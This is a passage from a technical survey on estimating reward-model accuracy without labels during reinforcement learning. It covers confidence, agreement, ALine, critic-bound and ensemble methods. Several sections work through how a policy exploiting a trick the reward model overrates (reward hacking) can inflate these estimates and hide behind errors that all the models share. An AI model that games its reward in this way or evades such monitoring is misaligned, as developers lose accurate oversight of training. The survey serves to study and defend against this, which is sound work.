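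LeVine and colleagues then varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. With a few changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became more overconfident. With many changes, confidence also dropped sharply, and calibration was better than on the original text. LeVine and colleagues point out that the original preferences may no longer apply to text that scrambled. Still, the pattern makes sense, since a reward model can be well calibrated on nonsense by giving every pair a small margin. The translated summaries behaved like summaries with about 15% of their words changed, which is in the overconfident range.

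A policy in training usually writes fluent text on familiar prompts, so its outputs are probably closer to mild shift than to scrambled words. Under mild shift, confidence fell less than accuracy did. Changes to the posts also had much less effect than changes to the summaries, which is another problem for reinforcement learning, where the prompts stay the same and the outputs change.

The experiment covers one small reward model and says nothing about optimization, since nobody chose the translations for their high scores.

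### Margins on fixed preference data

Evidence from 2026 confirms that larger margins go with higher accuracy when the data don't shift. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on users' follow-up messages to a chatbot, which often show whether an answer was satisfactory. They fitted a two-parameter curve from margin to confidence on half of RM-Bench's normal pairs and tested it on the other half. The expected calibration error was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model trained in the usual way.

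The two reward models ranked 77% and 78% of all the pairs correctly. Accuracy was 87% on the pairs with a margin above 0.2, which made up about half the data, so it must have been about 67% to 70% on the rest. The margin therefore separates easier pairs from harder ones. But most of the small-margin pairs were still ranked correctly, so an estimator that counts small margins as errors, as ATC does, can misestimate accuracy when the share of small margins changes.

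In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same relation in a language model that compares two outputs and answers with a single letter. The margin is the difference between the log probabilities of the two letters. On a public set of preference pairs, accuracy rose sharply with the margin. They then had a trained version of the model reconsider its verdict in writing only when the margin was below 5. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.8% without reconsidering, 81.1% when the model reconsidered only verdicts with small margins, and 82.9% when it always reconsidered. Most of the verdicts that reconsidering could correct therefore had small margins.

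A margin of 5 corresponds to a confidence of 99.3%, so the model reconsidered many verdicts to which it had assigned almost 100% probability. This is a good reason not to compute average confidence from a language model judge's raw probabilities. ATC is less affected by this problem because it uses only the order of the margins.

Both studies used fixed data. Peng and colleagues also fitted and tested their curve on pairs from the same benchmark, so the low calibration error doesn't show how well the curve would fit a policy's new outputs.

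### Calibration on a policy's own answers

The best evidence from an actual training run still comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor. Their mathematics judge had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for their next-word judge, each measured on the answers of the policy it trained. They fitted each judge's two calibration parameters on the same 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models and froze them before training began.

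Given the calibration errors, average confidence over the whole run would have misestimated the share of correct verdicts by at most 7.4 points for the first judge and 14.1 for the second. The next-word judge's average reward was 9 to 13 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, about twice the gap of the better judge. One judge's confidence can therefore be much more reliable than another's, even when both are built on the same model with the same prompt and calibration labels.

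Whether a correction carries over to other subjects also depends on the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the correction fitted on mathematics to fixed sets of answers in four other areas. It lowered the first judge's calibration error in every area, for example from 0.118 to 0.088 on graduate-level science questions. It raised the next-word judge's error in every area, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction-following tasks. The first judge was still overconfident about code. Only 74% of the programs to which it gave a raw probability above 0.9 were correct, perhaps because a judge that reads code without running it misses rare cases. Refitting the correction on 100 labeled programs reduced the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

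The judge was also overconfident in the run on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to calibration labels of mixed difficulty, which poorly matched a run where 83% of the answers were wrong. Shuffling pairs prevents such a shift in class frequencies, but the difficulty of the pairs can still change, and a margin that meant 80% accuracy on easy comparisons may correspond to lower accuracy on hard ones.

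An ordinary reward model can't replace the judge in these calculations, because the score of a single output has no fixed zero. Margins, the differences between two outputs' scores, avoid this problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor tried the replacement with a widely used reward model, passing each raw score through the sigmoid function. The results averaged 0.90, but 47% of the answers were correct.

None of these results come from applying ATC or DoC to a reinforcement learning run, and the judge's good calibration was measured on a run without reward hacking. Confidence methods are least reliable when the policy finds an exploit.

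### How policy drift distorts the estimates

When a policy's outputs become more alike, as Dou and colleagues observed, the margins shrink even if the reward model ranks pairs as well as before. In the earlier Gaussian example, quality and error had equal variances and pair accuracy was 75%. Suppose training halves every difference in quality and in error. The reward model still ranks 75% of pairs correctly, but its margins are half as large. The share of pairs below the ATC threshold rises from 25% to 48%, so the estimated accuracy falls from 75% to 52%. A developer relying on that estimate would wrongly conclude that the reward model had become almost useless.

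An exploit has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of an overrated trick, the reward model correctly ranks 10% of pairs in which only one output uses the trick and 75% of all other pairs. Assume the reward model always prefers the output with the trick by a large margin, and the margins in all other pairs are the same as at the start. The initial policy never uses the trick, so the reward model ranks 75% of the old pairs correctly, and the ATC threshold is set so that the other 25% fall below it.

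Once half of the outputs use the trick, exactly one output uses it in half of the pairs. All of those pairs are above the threshold, along with 75% of the others. The ATC estimate is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 75% = 87.5%,

while the true accuracy is 42.5%. The other estimators do little better. If the reward model was calibrated on the old pairs and the trick wins a margin of 3 points, which corresponds to 95% confidence, average confidence and DoC both give 85%.

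| Share of outputs using the trick | True accuracy, two current outputs | ATC estimate | True accuracy, one current and one initial output | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 63% | 79.5% | 68.5% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 87.5% | 42.5% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 69% | 77% | 13% | 99% |

The estimate rises whenever the accuracy falls. It is worst for pairs of a current and an initial output, which should show whether the policy has improved. When 95% of outputs use the trick, ATC estimates 99% accuracy on these pairs, but the reward model ranks 13% of them correctly.

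ATC's estimate hardly improves when the old data includes the trick. If 2% of the initial policy's outputs use it, accuracy on the old pairs is 72.5%, and the ATC estimate for the new pairs is still 86%. The old labels show that the reward model misranks outputs that use the trick, and reweighting the old pairs with a rule for the trick gives the correct 42.5%. ATC loses this information because it uses the labels only to calculate one overall error rate.

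A rise in the ATC estimate from 75% to 87.5% might make a developer suspicious, because there is no obvious reason for two outputs of the same policy to become easier to rank during training, especially if the outputs are growing more alike. But the two distortions can occur together and cancel. If half of the outputs use the trick and the margins in all the other pairs are half as large as before, ATC gives 76%, almost the same as before training, while the true accuracy is still 42.5%.

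## Predicting accuracy from agreement between reward models

Confidence methods miss an exploit because the confidence comes from the same reward model that makes the mistake. If a second reward model doesn't make the same mistake, the two models will rank some pairs of outputs differently, and a developer can count those pairs without labels. Comparison methods estimate accuracy from these counts.

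Agreement alone sets only loose limits on the accuracy of two reward models. When the models rank a pair differently, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share d of the pairs, their average accuracy is at least d/2 and at most 1 − d/2. Two models that agree on 62.5% of pairs could therefore have an average accuracy anywhere from 19% to 81%. To narrow that range, a developer has to assume something about how the two models' errors are related.

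### Three reward models with independent errors

The simplest assumption is that errors are independent, so that one model's mistake on a pair makes another model's mistake on it no more likely. Write a₁ and a₂ for the pair accuracies of two reward models and g₁₂ for the share of pairs on which they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

g₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),

which rearranges to

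(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 2g₁₂ − 1.

Two models give one equation with two unknowns. A third model adds one unknown and two equations, and the agreement rates then determine every accuracy:

2a₁ − 1 = √((2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)).

If all three agreement rates are 62.5%, each bracket is 0.25, the right side is 0.5, and each model's accuracy is 75%. If the rates are instead 62%, 59% and 56%, the accuracies are 80%, 70% and 65%. The calculation uses no labels, old or new, and unlabeled pairs cost little to collect. With 10,000 pairs from different prompts, the standard error of each accuracy estimate in the 62.5% example is about 0.8 percentage points.

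Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2015) published a more general version that also handles classes of unequal size, and *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Shuffled preference pairs are the easy case because both classes are equally common.

Replacing every accuracy a with 1 − a leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so the formula gives the same estimates for three models that beat chance as for three that fall equally far below it. The developer has to assume that more than half of the models beat chance, and an exploit can make that assumption false. If three reward models with independent errors each fall to 42.5% accuracy, the formula gives 57.5% for each.

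The independence assumption causes more trouble. If the models share most of their mistakes and agree on 95% of pairs, the formula gives an accuracy of 97% regardless of their true accuracy. Errors can be correlated just because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose every model has 95% accuracy on an easy half of the pairs and 55% on a hard half, and the models err independently within each half. They agree on 90.5% of the easy pairs and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. The formula then gives an accuracy of 82%, while the true accuracy is 75%.

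The formula measures how well each model tracks whatever the three have in common. Suppose three reward models all tend to score longer outputs higher, each with independent noise, and people don't care about length. The formula then gives the rate at which each model scores the longer output higher, which could be 80% while true accuracy is 50%.

A developer can test the assumption on old pairs that have labels. In the example with easy and hard pairs, the accuracy measured with labels would be 75%, while the formula gives 82%, and this gap reveals the correlation. But the correlation can change on the policy's new outputs, and it increases if the policy finds a mistake that all the models make.

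### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, make a different assumption and need only two models. They train the same network twice with different random choices and use how often the two models disagree as an estimate of their error rate.

To see why this could work, imagine training a large number of reward models that differ only in their random choices. For a given pair, let q be the share of them that prefer the first output. Two models drawn at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Now suppose the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that among pairs with a given q, the first output is the better one in a share q of cases. A randomly drawn model is then wrong with probability

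q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which equals the disagreement rate. If 80% of the models prefer one output, for example, both figures are 32%. Averaging over all pairs gives an equality between disagreement and error, and it holds on any data where the ensemble is calibrated.

In tests on photographs and house numbers, this equality held well. When Jiang and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data, the test error was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate. When both networks saw the same data in a different order or from different starting weights, it was 1.0 to 1.3 times. At a ratio of 1.3, networks with a 25% error rate would disagree on about 19% of inputs. The researchers also trained networks on one style of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on another. For pretrained networks, the equality held approximately in nine of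 the twelve combinations.

The calibration and independence assumptions give different accuracy estimates from the same agreement rate. If reward models agree on 62.5% of pairs, the three-model formula gives 75% accuracy and the disagreement estimate gives 62.5%. The two assumptions can't both hold, because independent errors would leave a large ensemble badly calibrated. About three quarters of its members would choose the better output in every pair, so a 75% vote would be right every time instead of 75% of the time. In the example with easy and hard pairs, the true accuracy is 75%, while the disagreement estimate is 70.5% and the formula gives 82%. Copying makes both estimates too high. For example, at 95% agreement, the disagreement estimate is 95%.

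In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the argument is circular, since checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires new labels. They also show that the disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the ensemble's averaged probabilities. The method is therefore a confidence method applied to a group of models, and like other confidence methods it fails when confidence does not match accuracy. In their experiments, ensembles were less well calibrated the more their members disagreed, even on data without a shift, so the estimate was least reliable where a developer would most want it. Jiang and colleagues added the point about circularity to the final version of their paper.

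Another disadvantage of preference pairs is that two models that are both wrong always agree, because there are only two possible rankings. In a problem with a thousand classes, they would often choose different wrong answers and so disagree.

### Agreement on the line

Agreement can help predict accuracy even where the two aren't equal. Miller and colleagues plotted many classifiers' accuracies on new data against their accuracies on old data, and found that the points often lay close to a straight line. That line can be used to predict a classifier's new accuracy from its old one, but fitting it requires labels for the new data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead plotted how often each pair of classifiers agreed on new data against how often they agreed on old data. The agreement rates formed a line when the accuracies did, with nearly the same slope and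 intercept, but not otherwise.

The lines fit best on a probit scale, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 90% becomes 1.28. Applied to reward models, the method, called ALine, has five steps:

1. Collect several reward models and measure each one's accuracy on the old labeled pairs.
2. For every two models, measure how often they agree on the old pairs and on the new ones.
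3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a straight line from old agreement to new agreement.
4. Check the fit. If the points don't lie close to the line, don't trust the estimate.
5. Convert each model's old accuracy to a probit, apply the line, and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose two reward models agreed on 80% of the old pairs and agree on 74.5% of the new ones, while another two agreed on 90% and now agree on 85.4%. If these rates are converted to probits, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.1. A reward model with 75% accuracy on the old pairs has a probit of 0.67, so the line predicts a probit of 0.51 on the new pairs, which is an accuracy of 69%.

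Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, makes more use of each model's own agreement rates. For every two models, it sets

average probit of their new accuracies = probit of new agreement + slope × (average probit of their old accuracies − probit of old agreement).

Each pair of models gives one such equation, and a least-squares fit finds the accuracies that best satisfy all the equations. A unique solution requires at least three models.

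The table gives the average errors of ALine-D, ATC and the plain disagreement estimate in percentage points. Fit is the R² of the agreement line, which is 1 when all the points lie on the line.

| New data | Fit of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
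| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 images with added fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images from later years and other regions | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17 tumor slides | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

ALine-D's advantage over ATC is small on the shifts where the line fits well. Its main benefit is the check in step 4, which correctly marks the last two rows as unreliable. No confidence method has a comparable check. ALine also did better than ATC on classifiers with low accuracy. The line fails on the tumor task, which is the only task in the table with two classes, like a preference pair, but one case isn't enough to show that the number of classes is the cause.

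*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators, including agreement-on-the-line, ATC and DoC, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most estimators did well on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise but generally failed on natural shifts.

### Making reward models different enough

Baek and colleagues used 50 to more than 150 networks for each shift, and few developers could train that many reward models. They also tried using checkpoints from a single training run instead. The resulting estimates were somewhat worse than with independent networks but still useful, with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

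Those networks had trained from scratch for many passes through the data, whereas a reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model and changes only a little. Several such models may rely on what they learned in pretraining and make the same mistakes on unfamiliar text. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making lightly fine-tuned models differ: random starting values for the output layer (the head), different orders of the training examples, and different subsets of the data. Only randomizing the head reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the models agreed too often on new data, so the accuracy estimates were too high.

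For two small language models that answered questions about Reddit posts, ALine-D's average error was 3.5% of the true score with random heads, 9.6% with a different order and 13.9% with different subsets. Fitting the line also requires models with a range of accuracies, so the experimenters stopped training at different points.

Combining several base models also worked, at least for language tasks. After fine-tuning on the same task, models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families fell on one accuracy line, and their agreement rates fell on the same line. With this mix of models, ALine-D's error was 3.6% of the true score on questions about Amazon reviews, compared with 24.4% for ATC. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the errors were 2.9% and 6.3%.

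A reward model already has a small head, so adding random heads is an obvious way to get several models to compare. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes getting ten reward models by training ten heads on one shared language model with two billion parameters. Adding heads hardly increases the storage or compute needed. But all ten heads use the same internal features, so none of them has access to information those features leave out.

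Downloaded reward models offer more variety, but agreement-on-the-line may not hold for them. It failed in the 2024 experiments when models had not been fine-tuned on the old data, and the same may happen with reward models that someone else trained on other preference data. Fine-tuning each one on the developer's own old pairs would make them more like the models for which it worked. Those experiments covered classification and question answering, not judgments of long texts.

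### Where the line bends or reverses

ALine assumes a straight line, but the true relation can curve. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work that found a curve when the mix of subgroups changed. A policy changes the mix in this way when it writes more of some kinds of output and less of others. A curve is especially harmful when reward models agree with one another more often than they are right, because the developer then has to extend the line below the points it was fitted to. For example, the developer might fit the line to agreement rates of 80% to 90% and extend it down to an accuracy of 75%.

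Sanyal and colleagues also found cases where the line slopes the other way, so the classifiers with the best accuracy on old data have the worst on new data. The cause was a combination of some wrong training labels and input features that only happened to go with the right label. A classifier that memorizes wrong labels has to use irrelevant features to do it, and when those features change in the new data, its predictions change too.

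They tested this on more than 400 networks with satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. They gave each training label a 50% chance of corruption. Among networks that fitted every training label, those more accurate on old data were less accurate on new data. With clean labels, the usual positive correlation returned. It also returned, though more weakly, when networks trained on the noisy labels stopped short of memorizing them. In a simpler linear example, adding training data raised accuracy on old data but lowered it on new data, because there were more wrong labels to memorize.

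Preference data meet both conditions. Individual labels are noisy, and features such as length often correlate with preference without causing it. Stopping training before the reward model memorizes its labels is therefore a sensible precaution when using ALine. ALine's check may not catch a reversal, because reward models that all rely on length can keep agreeing about new outputs while their accuracy falls.

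The check can pass when it shouldn't, for example if all the reward models prefer outputs with the trick that half of the policy's outputs now use. Half of the new pairs contain exactly one such output, and the models agree on all of those pairs. They agree on the other half as often as before, so agreement rates of 76%, 80% and 84% on the old pairs become 88%, 90% and 92%. On the probit scale, the three points lie almost perfectly on a line (R² above 0.99). ALine then estimates 87% accuracy for a reward model whose accuracy has fallen from 75% to 42.5%.

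### A worst-case bound from a trained critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper bound on the error instead of a best guess. Their method needs only one reward model and a critic, a second model trained to disagree with the first.

A reward model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the correct labels. Its error on new pairs therefore equals its error on old pairs plus the increase in that disagreement from old to new. The correct labels for new pairs are unknown, so the critic stands in for them. The developer trains it to agree with the reward model on old pairs and disagree on new ones as much as possible. Then

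error on new pairs ≤ error on old pairs + (critic's disagreement on new pairs − critic's disagreement on old pairs) + sampling allowance.

The bound requires the reward model's disagreement with the critic to increase by at least as much as its disagreement with the correct labels. The critic therefore has to find labels that make the reward model look at least as inaccurate as the correct labels would.

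Suppose the reward model misranks 25% of the old pairs, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of held-out old pairs and 35% of held-out new ones. With 10,000 pairs of each kind, the sampling allowance for 99% confidence is 3.4 points. The error on new pairs is then at most 25 + (35 − 5) + 3.4 = 58.4%, so accuracy is at least 41.6%.

The critic is easy to train on preference pairs. Rosenfeld and Garg had to derive a special loss for problems with many classes, but with two classes it reduces to the ordinary logistic loss with the label reversed. A developer could add a new head to the reward model and train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the reward model's own rankings as labels on old pairs and the opposite rankings on new ones.

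Rosenfeld and Garg compared the bound with other estimators on 11 image datasets. The table leaves out classifiers trained to hide the difference between old and new data.

| Method | Share of shifts where true error was no higher than predicted | Average error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 |
| DoC | 17% | 10.6 |
| ATC | 29% | 6.7 |
| Critic using internal features | 100% | 28.1 |
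| Critic using class scores | 99% | 14.9 |
| Critic using class scores, no sampling allowance | 76% | 8.9 |

ATC's estimates were the most accurate on average, but they overestimated accuracy on 71% of the shifts. The critic's bounds were almost never wrong, though they were often far from the true accuracy.

The tighter bounds came from a critic whose only input was the classifier's score for each class. That critic is useless for an ordinary reward model, whose only score for a pair is the margin. A linear critic that takes the margin as input and treats both orders of a pair alike can only keep every ranking or reverse them all. Its disagreement with the reward model is therefore the same on old and new pairs, so the bound always equals the error on the old pairs. The developer has to use the reward model's internal features instead and accept the looser bound.

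In exchange, the critic can handle the exploit that misled the other estimators. If no old output uses the trick and half of the new ones do, the critic can reverse the ranking of every new pair with exactly one such output without changing its rankings of old pairs. Ignoring the sampling allowance, the error bound is 25% + 50% = 75%, so accuracy is at least 25%. The true accuracy is 42.5%, so the bound holds. However, the critic would give the same bound if the new habit were a real improvement that the reward model had correctly rewarded. Any new feature that could hide errors loosens the bound, and as the policy changes further, the bound is likely to become too loose to rule out any level of accuracy.

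The condition can also fail. Rosenfeld and Garg defend it on the grounds that nobody chooses the test data or the correct labels to make the classifier fail. This defense is weaker for a policy's outputs, because reinforcement learning favors outputs that the reward model overrates. The condition then depends on whether the reward model's internal features reflect the exploit. If they barely distinguish true claims from false ones, a critic built on them can't represent people's preference for the true ones. The effect appears in classifiers trained to make old and new data look alike, for which the bound from class scores held on only 75% of shifts.

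*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the bound where old and new data overlap. There, the original method trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with the classifier on similar inputs, so the critic disagrees more than it should. ODD trains a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and weights each new input by how clearly it is new. In the paper's tests, the bounds became tighter and remained reliable. For a policy's long outputs, a classifier like this measures overlap better than exact probabilities, which would show almost no overlap.

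### Combining verifiers without labels

Researchers have applied the independence assumption to language model verifiers, which score many sampled answers to a question so that developers can pick a correct one. Lee and colleagues first tried the method of Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger unchanged, but it did worse than averaging the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings, presumably because the verifiers' errors were correlated.

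FUSE, their own method, tries to reduce the correlation before doing the algebra. It uses a cut-off to turn each verifier's score into a verdict of correct or incorrect. Under independence, certain ratios between the three-way and two-way correlations of the verdicts must be equal. These ratios can be calculated without labels, so FUSE chooses the cut-offs that make them as nearly equal as possible. It then estimates how often each verifier accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, uses these rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct, and tunes a weighted combination of the original scores to match those probabilities.

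Lee and colleagues tested FUSE on data from an earlier study. The data contained 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter language model, with scores from up to 33 verifiers, some of them reward models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a randomly chosen answer was correct 42.9% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest average score raised this to 60.1%, and FUSE raised it to 66.8%. Weaver, a method that had labels for 5% of the questions, reached 66.4%. Across ten settings, which used answers from two language models, FUSE beat three methods that used such labels in 19 of 30 comparisons and tied in one.

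FUSE helped less on harder questions. On a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, it chose a correct answer 54.3% of the time, versus 52.1% for a random choice and 51.4% for averaging. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlist, the verifiers were similar in quality and nearly independent, and FUSE and averaging both reached 63.8%.

FUSE can estimate the verifiers' accuracy separately for each question using only the current answers, so it doesn't rely on a correction that could become outdated when the policy changes. But these results measure how often it picks a correct answer, which doesn't establish that its accuracy estimates are close to the true values. A method that overestimates every verifier by the same amount could still combine them well.

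FUSE's check for correlated errors also fails on shuffled preference pairs. Swapping the two outputs reverses every model's ranking, so with a cut-off at a margin of zero, all the three-way correlations are zero however strongly the errors are related. The ratios are then also zero, so the check always passes. FUSE therefore suits verdicts on single answers better than rankings.

For rankings, a fourth reward model provides a different check. If errors are independent, then

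(2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₃₄ − 1) = (2g₁₃ − 1)(2g₂₄ − 1) = (2g₁₄ − 1)(2g₂₃ − 1).

Suppose models 1 and 2 share a base model and agree on 80% of pairs, while all the other agreement rates are 62.5%. The first product is 0.15 and the other two are 0.06, so the developer learns that something is wrong. But if all four models are equally correlated and any two of them agree on 95% of pairs, the three products are equal. The check can therefore detect a group of similar models within the ensemble, but it misses a mistake that all the models share.

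### A second model's surprise at an answer

Agreement between rankings uses one bit per pair from each model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, get a finer measure from the probability a second language model assigns to each token of an answer. Cross-model perplexity is high when the second model assigns low probability to the answer's tokens. Cross-model entropy is high when the second model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, whichever one the answer contains. Both take a single pass over the text, without generating new text.

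On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher cross-model perplexity than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. For the answering model's own entropy, the figure was 59%. The advantage shrank on school mathematics problems, at 62% against 58%, and disappeared on trivia questions without supporting text, at 75% against 78%. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct worked poorly, at 52% on MMLU and 60% on mathematics. (These last two averages leave out models of nearly equal accuracy.)

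The second model didn't have to be much better than the first. On MMLU, the signal's quality was unrelated to the difference in accuracy between the two models, and one of the best results, 90%, came from two models of the same size from different families. A stronger second model did help on trivia questions with supporting text. The worst result was also on those questions, where the signal fell to 42%, worse than chance, when Qwen checked the answers of a Mistral model with nearly the same accuracy. The answering model's own entropy reached 85%. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share.

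This measure predicts whether single answers are right, so estimating pair accuracy from it takes another step. A developer could treat the less surprising output in each pair as another model's vote in the three-model formula. A language model that never trained on preference data might make different mistakes from the reward models. But perplexity also depends on wording. Gorbett and Jana note that a correct answer phrased in an unexpected way gets high perplexity. Reinforcement learning changes a policy's phrasing along with its content.

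### What each method requires

No one has published a test of any of these estimators on a reward model at successive checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run. The table lists what a developer would need to run such a test.

| Method | How many models | How varied | Trained on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-model formula | Three, or four to check for uneven correlation | Independent errors, with more than half of the models above chance | Preferably different base models and separate preference data that reflect the same standards |
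| Disagreement estimate | Two | Different enough that the ensemble's vote shares match the true frequencies | The same kind of preference data, ideally in separate halves |
| ALine | At least three, preferably dozens | Random heads or different base models, with a range of accuracies | The source data, without memorizing noisy labels |
| Critic's bound | One reward model and a new critic at each checkpoint | A critic that can represent errors as damaging as the real ones | The reward model's rankings on old pairs and the reverse on new pairs |
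| FUSE | At least three; 7 to 33 in its tests | Different families, with more than half of the models above chance | No particular data, and no labels |

The models that produce the estimate should also not be used to compute the training reward. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics by rewarding answers that matched the consensus of other models. On problems like those in training, this gave most of the improvement that an answer key gave, though the comparison has no measure of random variation. But a policy trained on consensus can raise its reward by finding answers that the models wrongly agree on. Training then increases their agreement whether or not the answers are right, so agreement is no longer independent evidence of accuracy.

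## Errors that all the reward models share

Comparing reward models can expose a mistake only if at least one of them doesn't make it. If they all overrate the same outputs, their scores agree, and averaging them doesn't remove the error. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab work out how much error can stay hidden this way.

### Shared and private errors

Take J reward models whose scores are on a common scale. Afrin and Shihab write model j's score for an output as

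r_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where q is the output's true quality. The offset b_j is the same for all outputs to a given prompt, so it can't change how the model ranks them. The error e_j varies from output to output. In the simplest case it has two independent parts,

e_j = c + u_j,

where c is the shared error, identical for all the models, and u_j is model j's private error. If all the private errors have the same variance, averaging the J scores leaves an error with variance

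Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement is the average squared distance between each model's score and the group's mean score. If the models have the same offset, its expected value is

(J − 1)/J × Var(u).

The shared error moves all the scores up or down together, so it doesn't appear in the second formula. Disagreement therefore measures only the private errors, which averaging mostly removes.

The same formulas can use the correlation ρ between two models' errors. If each model's error has variance σ², the mean error has variance σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), and expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. The two add up to σ². With five models and σ² = 1:

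| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

If the models' individual errors stay the same size, the average score is most reliable when the models disagree most. But the size of those errors, σ², can also change during training, so a developer can't infer the average's reliability from the disagreement.

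### Why the scores can't reveal shared error

The proof takes two lines. Choose any function h of the prompt and output that averages zero for each prompt, add it to quality and subtract it from every model's error:

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j.

The shared error can be different without changing any of the scores, or anything computed from them. For example, if all the models give an answer an extra point for being presented as a list, either lists deserve that point or all the models overrate them by a point. The scores are the same in both cases.

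The consequences for pair accuracy can be large. Suppose quality and errors are independent and Gaussian, there are five reward models, and each has private error with variance 0.5. Quality and shared error together have variance 2. The earlier formula for Gaussian variables gives these accuracies:

| Variance of quality | Variance of shared error | Pair accuracy of one model | Pair accuracy of the average score |
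|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 85% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 72% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 59% | 60% |

In all three rows, the scores have the same distribution, any two models agree on 80% of pairs, and the expected disagreement is 0.4. A developer who has only the scores can't tell which row applies.

Further assumptions can get around this problem, as they can with the impossibility result for single classifiers. CARE, a method that Afrin and Shihab compare with theirs, assumes a particular structure for the hidden causes that influence several judges at once. Under those assumptions it can separate quality from shared error, but the scores alone aren't enough to verify the assumptions.

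### Searching for high scores

A policy doesn't produce errors at random, because training favors outputs with high scores. Afrin and Shihab study a simpler form of this pressure, best-of-n sampling with the average score of a group. If the mean error has variance v and a Gaussian distribution, the expected overstatement of the chosen output is at most

average offset + √(2v log n).

Going from 2 candidates to 32 makes the second term 2.2 times as large. Adding reward models reduces v, but not below the variance of the error they all share. In the middle row of the table above, v is 1.1 with five models and 1.0 with infinitely many, so adding more models to the five would lower the second term by at most 5%.

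The audits on real reward models used small policies and measured errors against a held-out reward model or an answer key. In one audit, two reward models scored up to 32 outputs for each of 120 prompts. When the two models' errors on each output were averaged, the largest error per prompt rose from a mean of 0.17 with 2 outputs to 1.02 with 32. With a single reward model, it rose from 0.23 to 1.16, so adding the second model reduced the largest error among 32 outputs by only about an eighth.

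The paper's abstract mentions that disagreement has limits as a diagnostic when search pressure increases. The results show that the errors grew, but they don't include figures for disagreement at each number of candidates, so they don't show whether disagreement rose or fell.

Another audit combined four reward models from three families. Their effective number,

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

was about 1.5, meaning that averaging the four reduced error variance only as much as averaging one and a half independent models would. With 32 candidates, the chosen output's overstatement was 33% lower than with a single model for one policy and 46% lower for another. The loss in quality compared with the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. Averaging therefore reduced exaggerated scores more than it improved the choice of output. These comparisons used only one single model and one group of four, so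 part of the difference may come from which models they were.

A later audit on school mathematics problems avoided this by testing every subset of a group of five reward models. The full group chose a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single models did on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. No other rule for combining the scores, including CARE, was detectably better than the plain average. The policy got only 3% of its attempts right, which made differences between the rules hard to detect.

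### Two outside measures of quality

To estimate shared error, a developer needs evidence from outside the group of reward models, such as an answer key, human ratings or another judge. A single noisy measure can mislead, because its own error can't be distinguished from shared error. If the measure gives q + η, where η is its error, then subtracting it from reward model j's score leaves e_j − η (ignoring the offset), and the same η appears in every model's estimated error.

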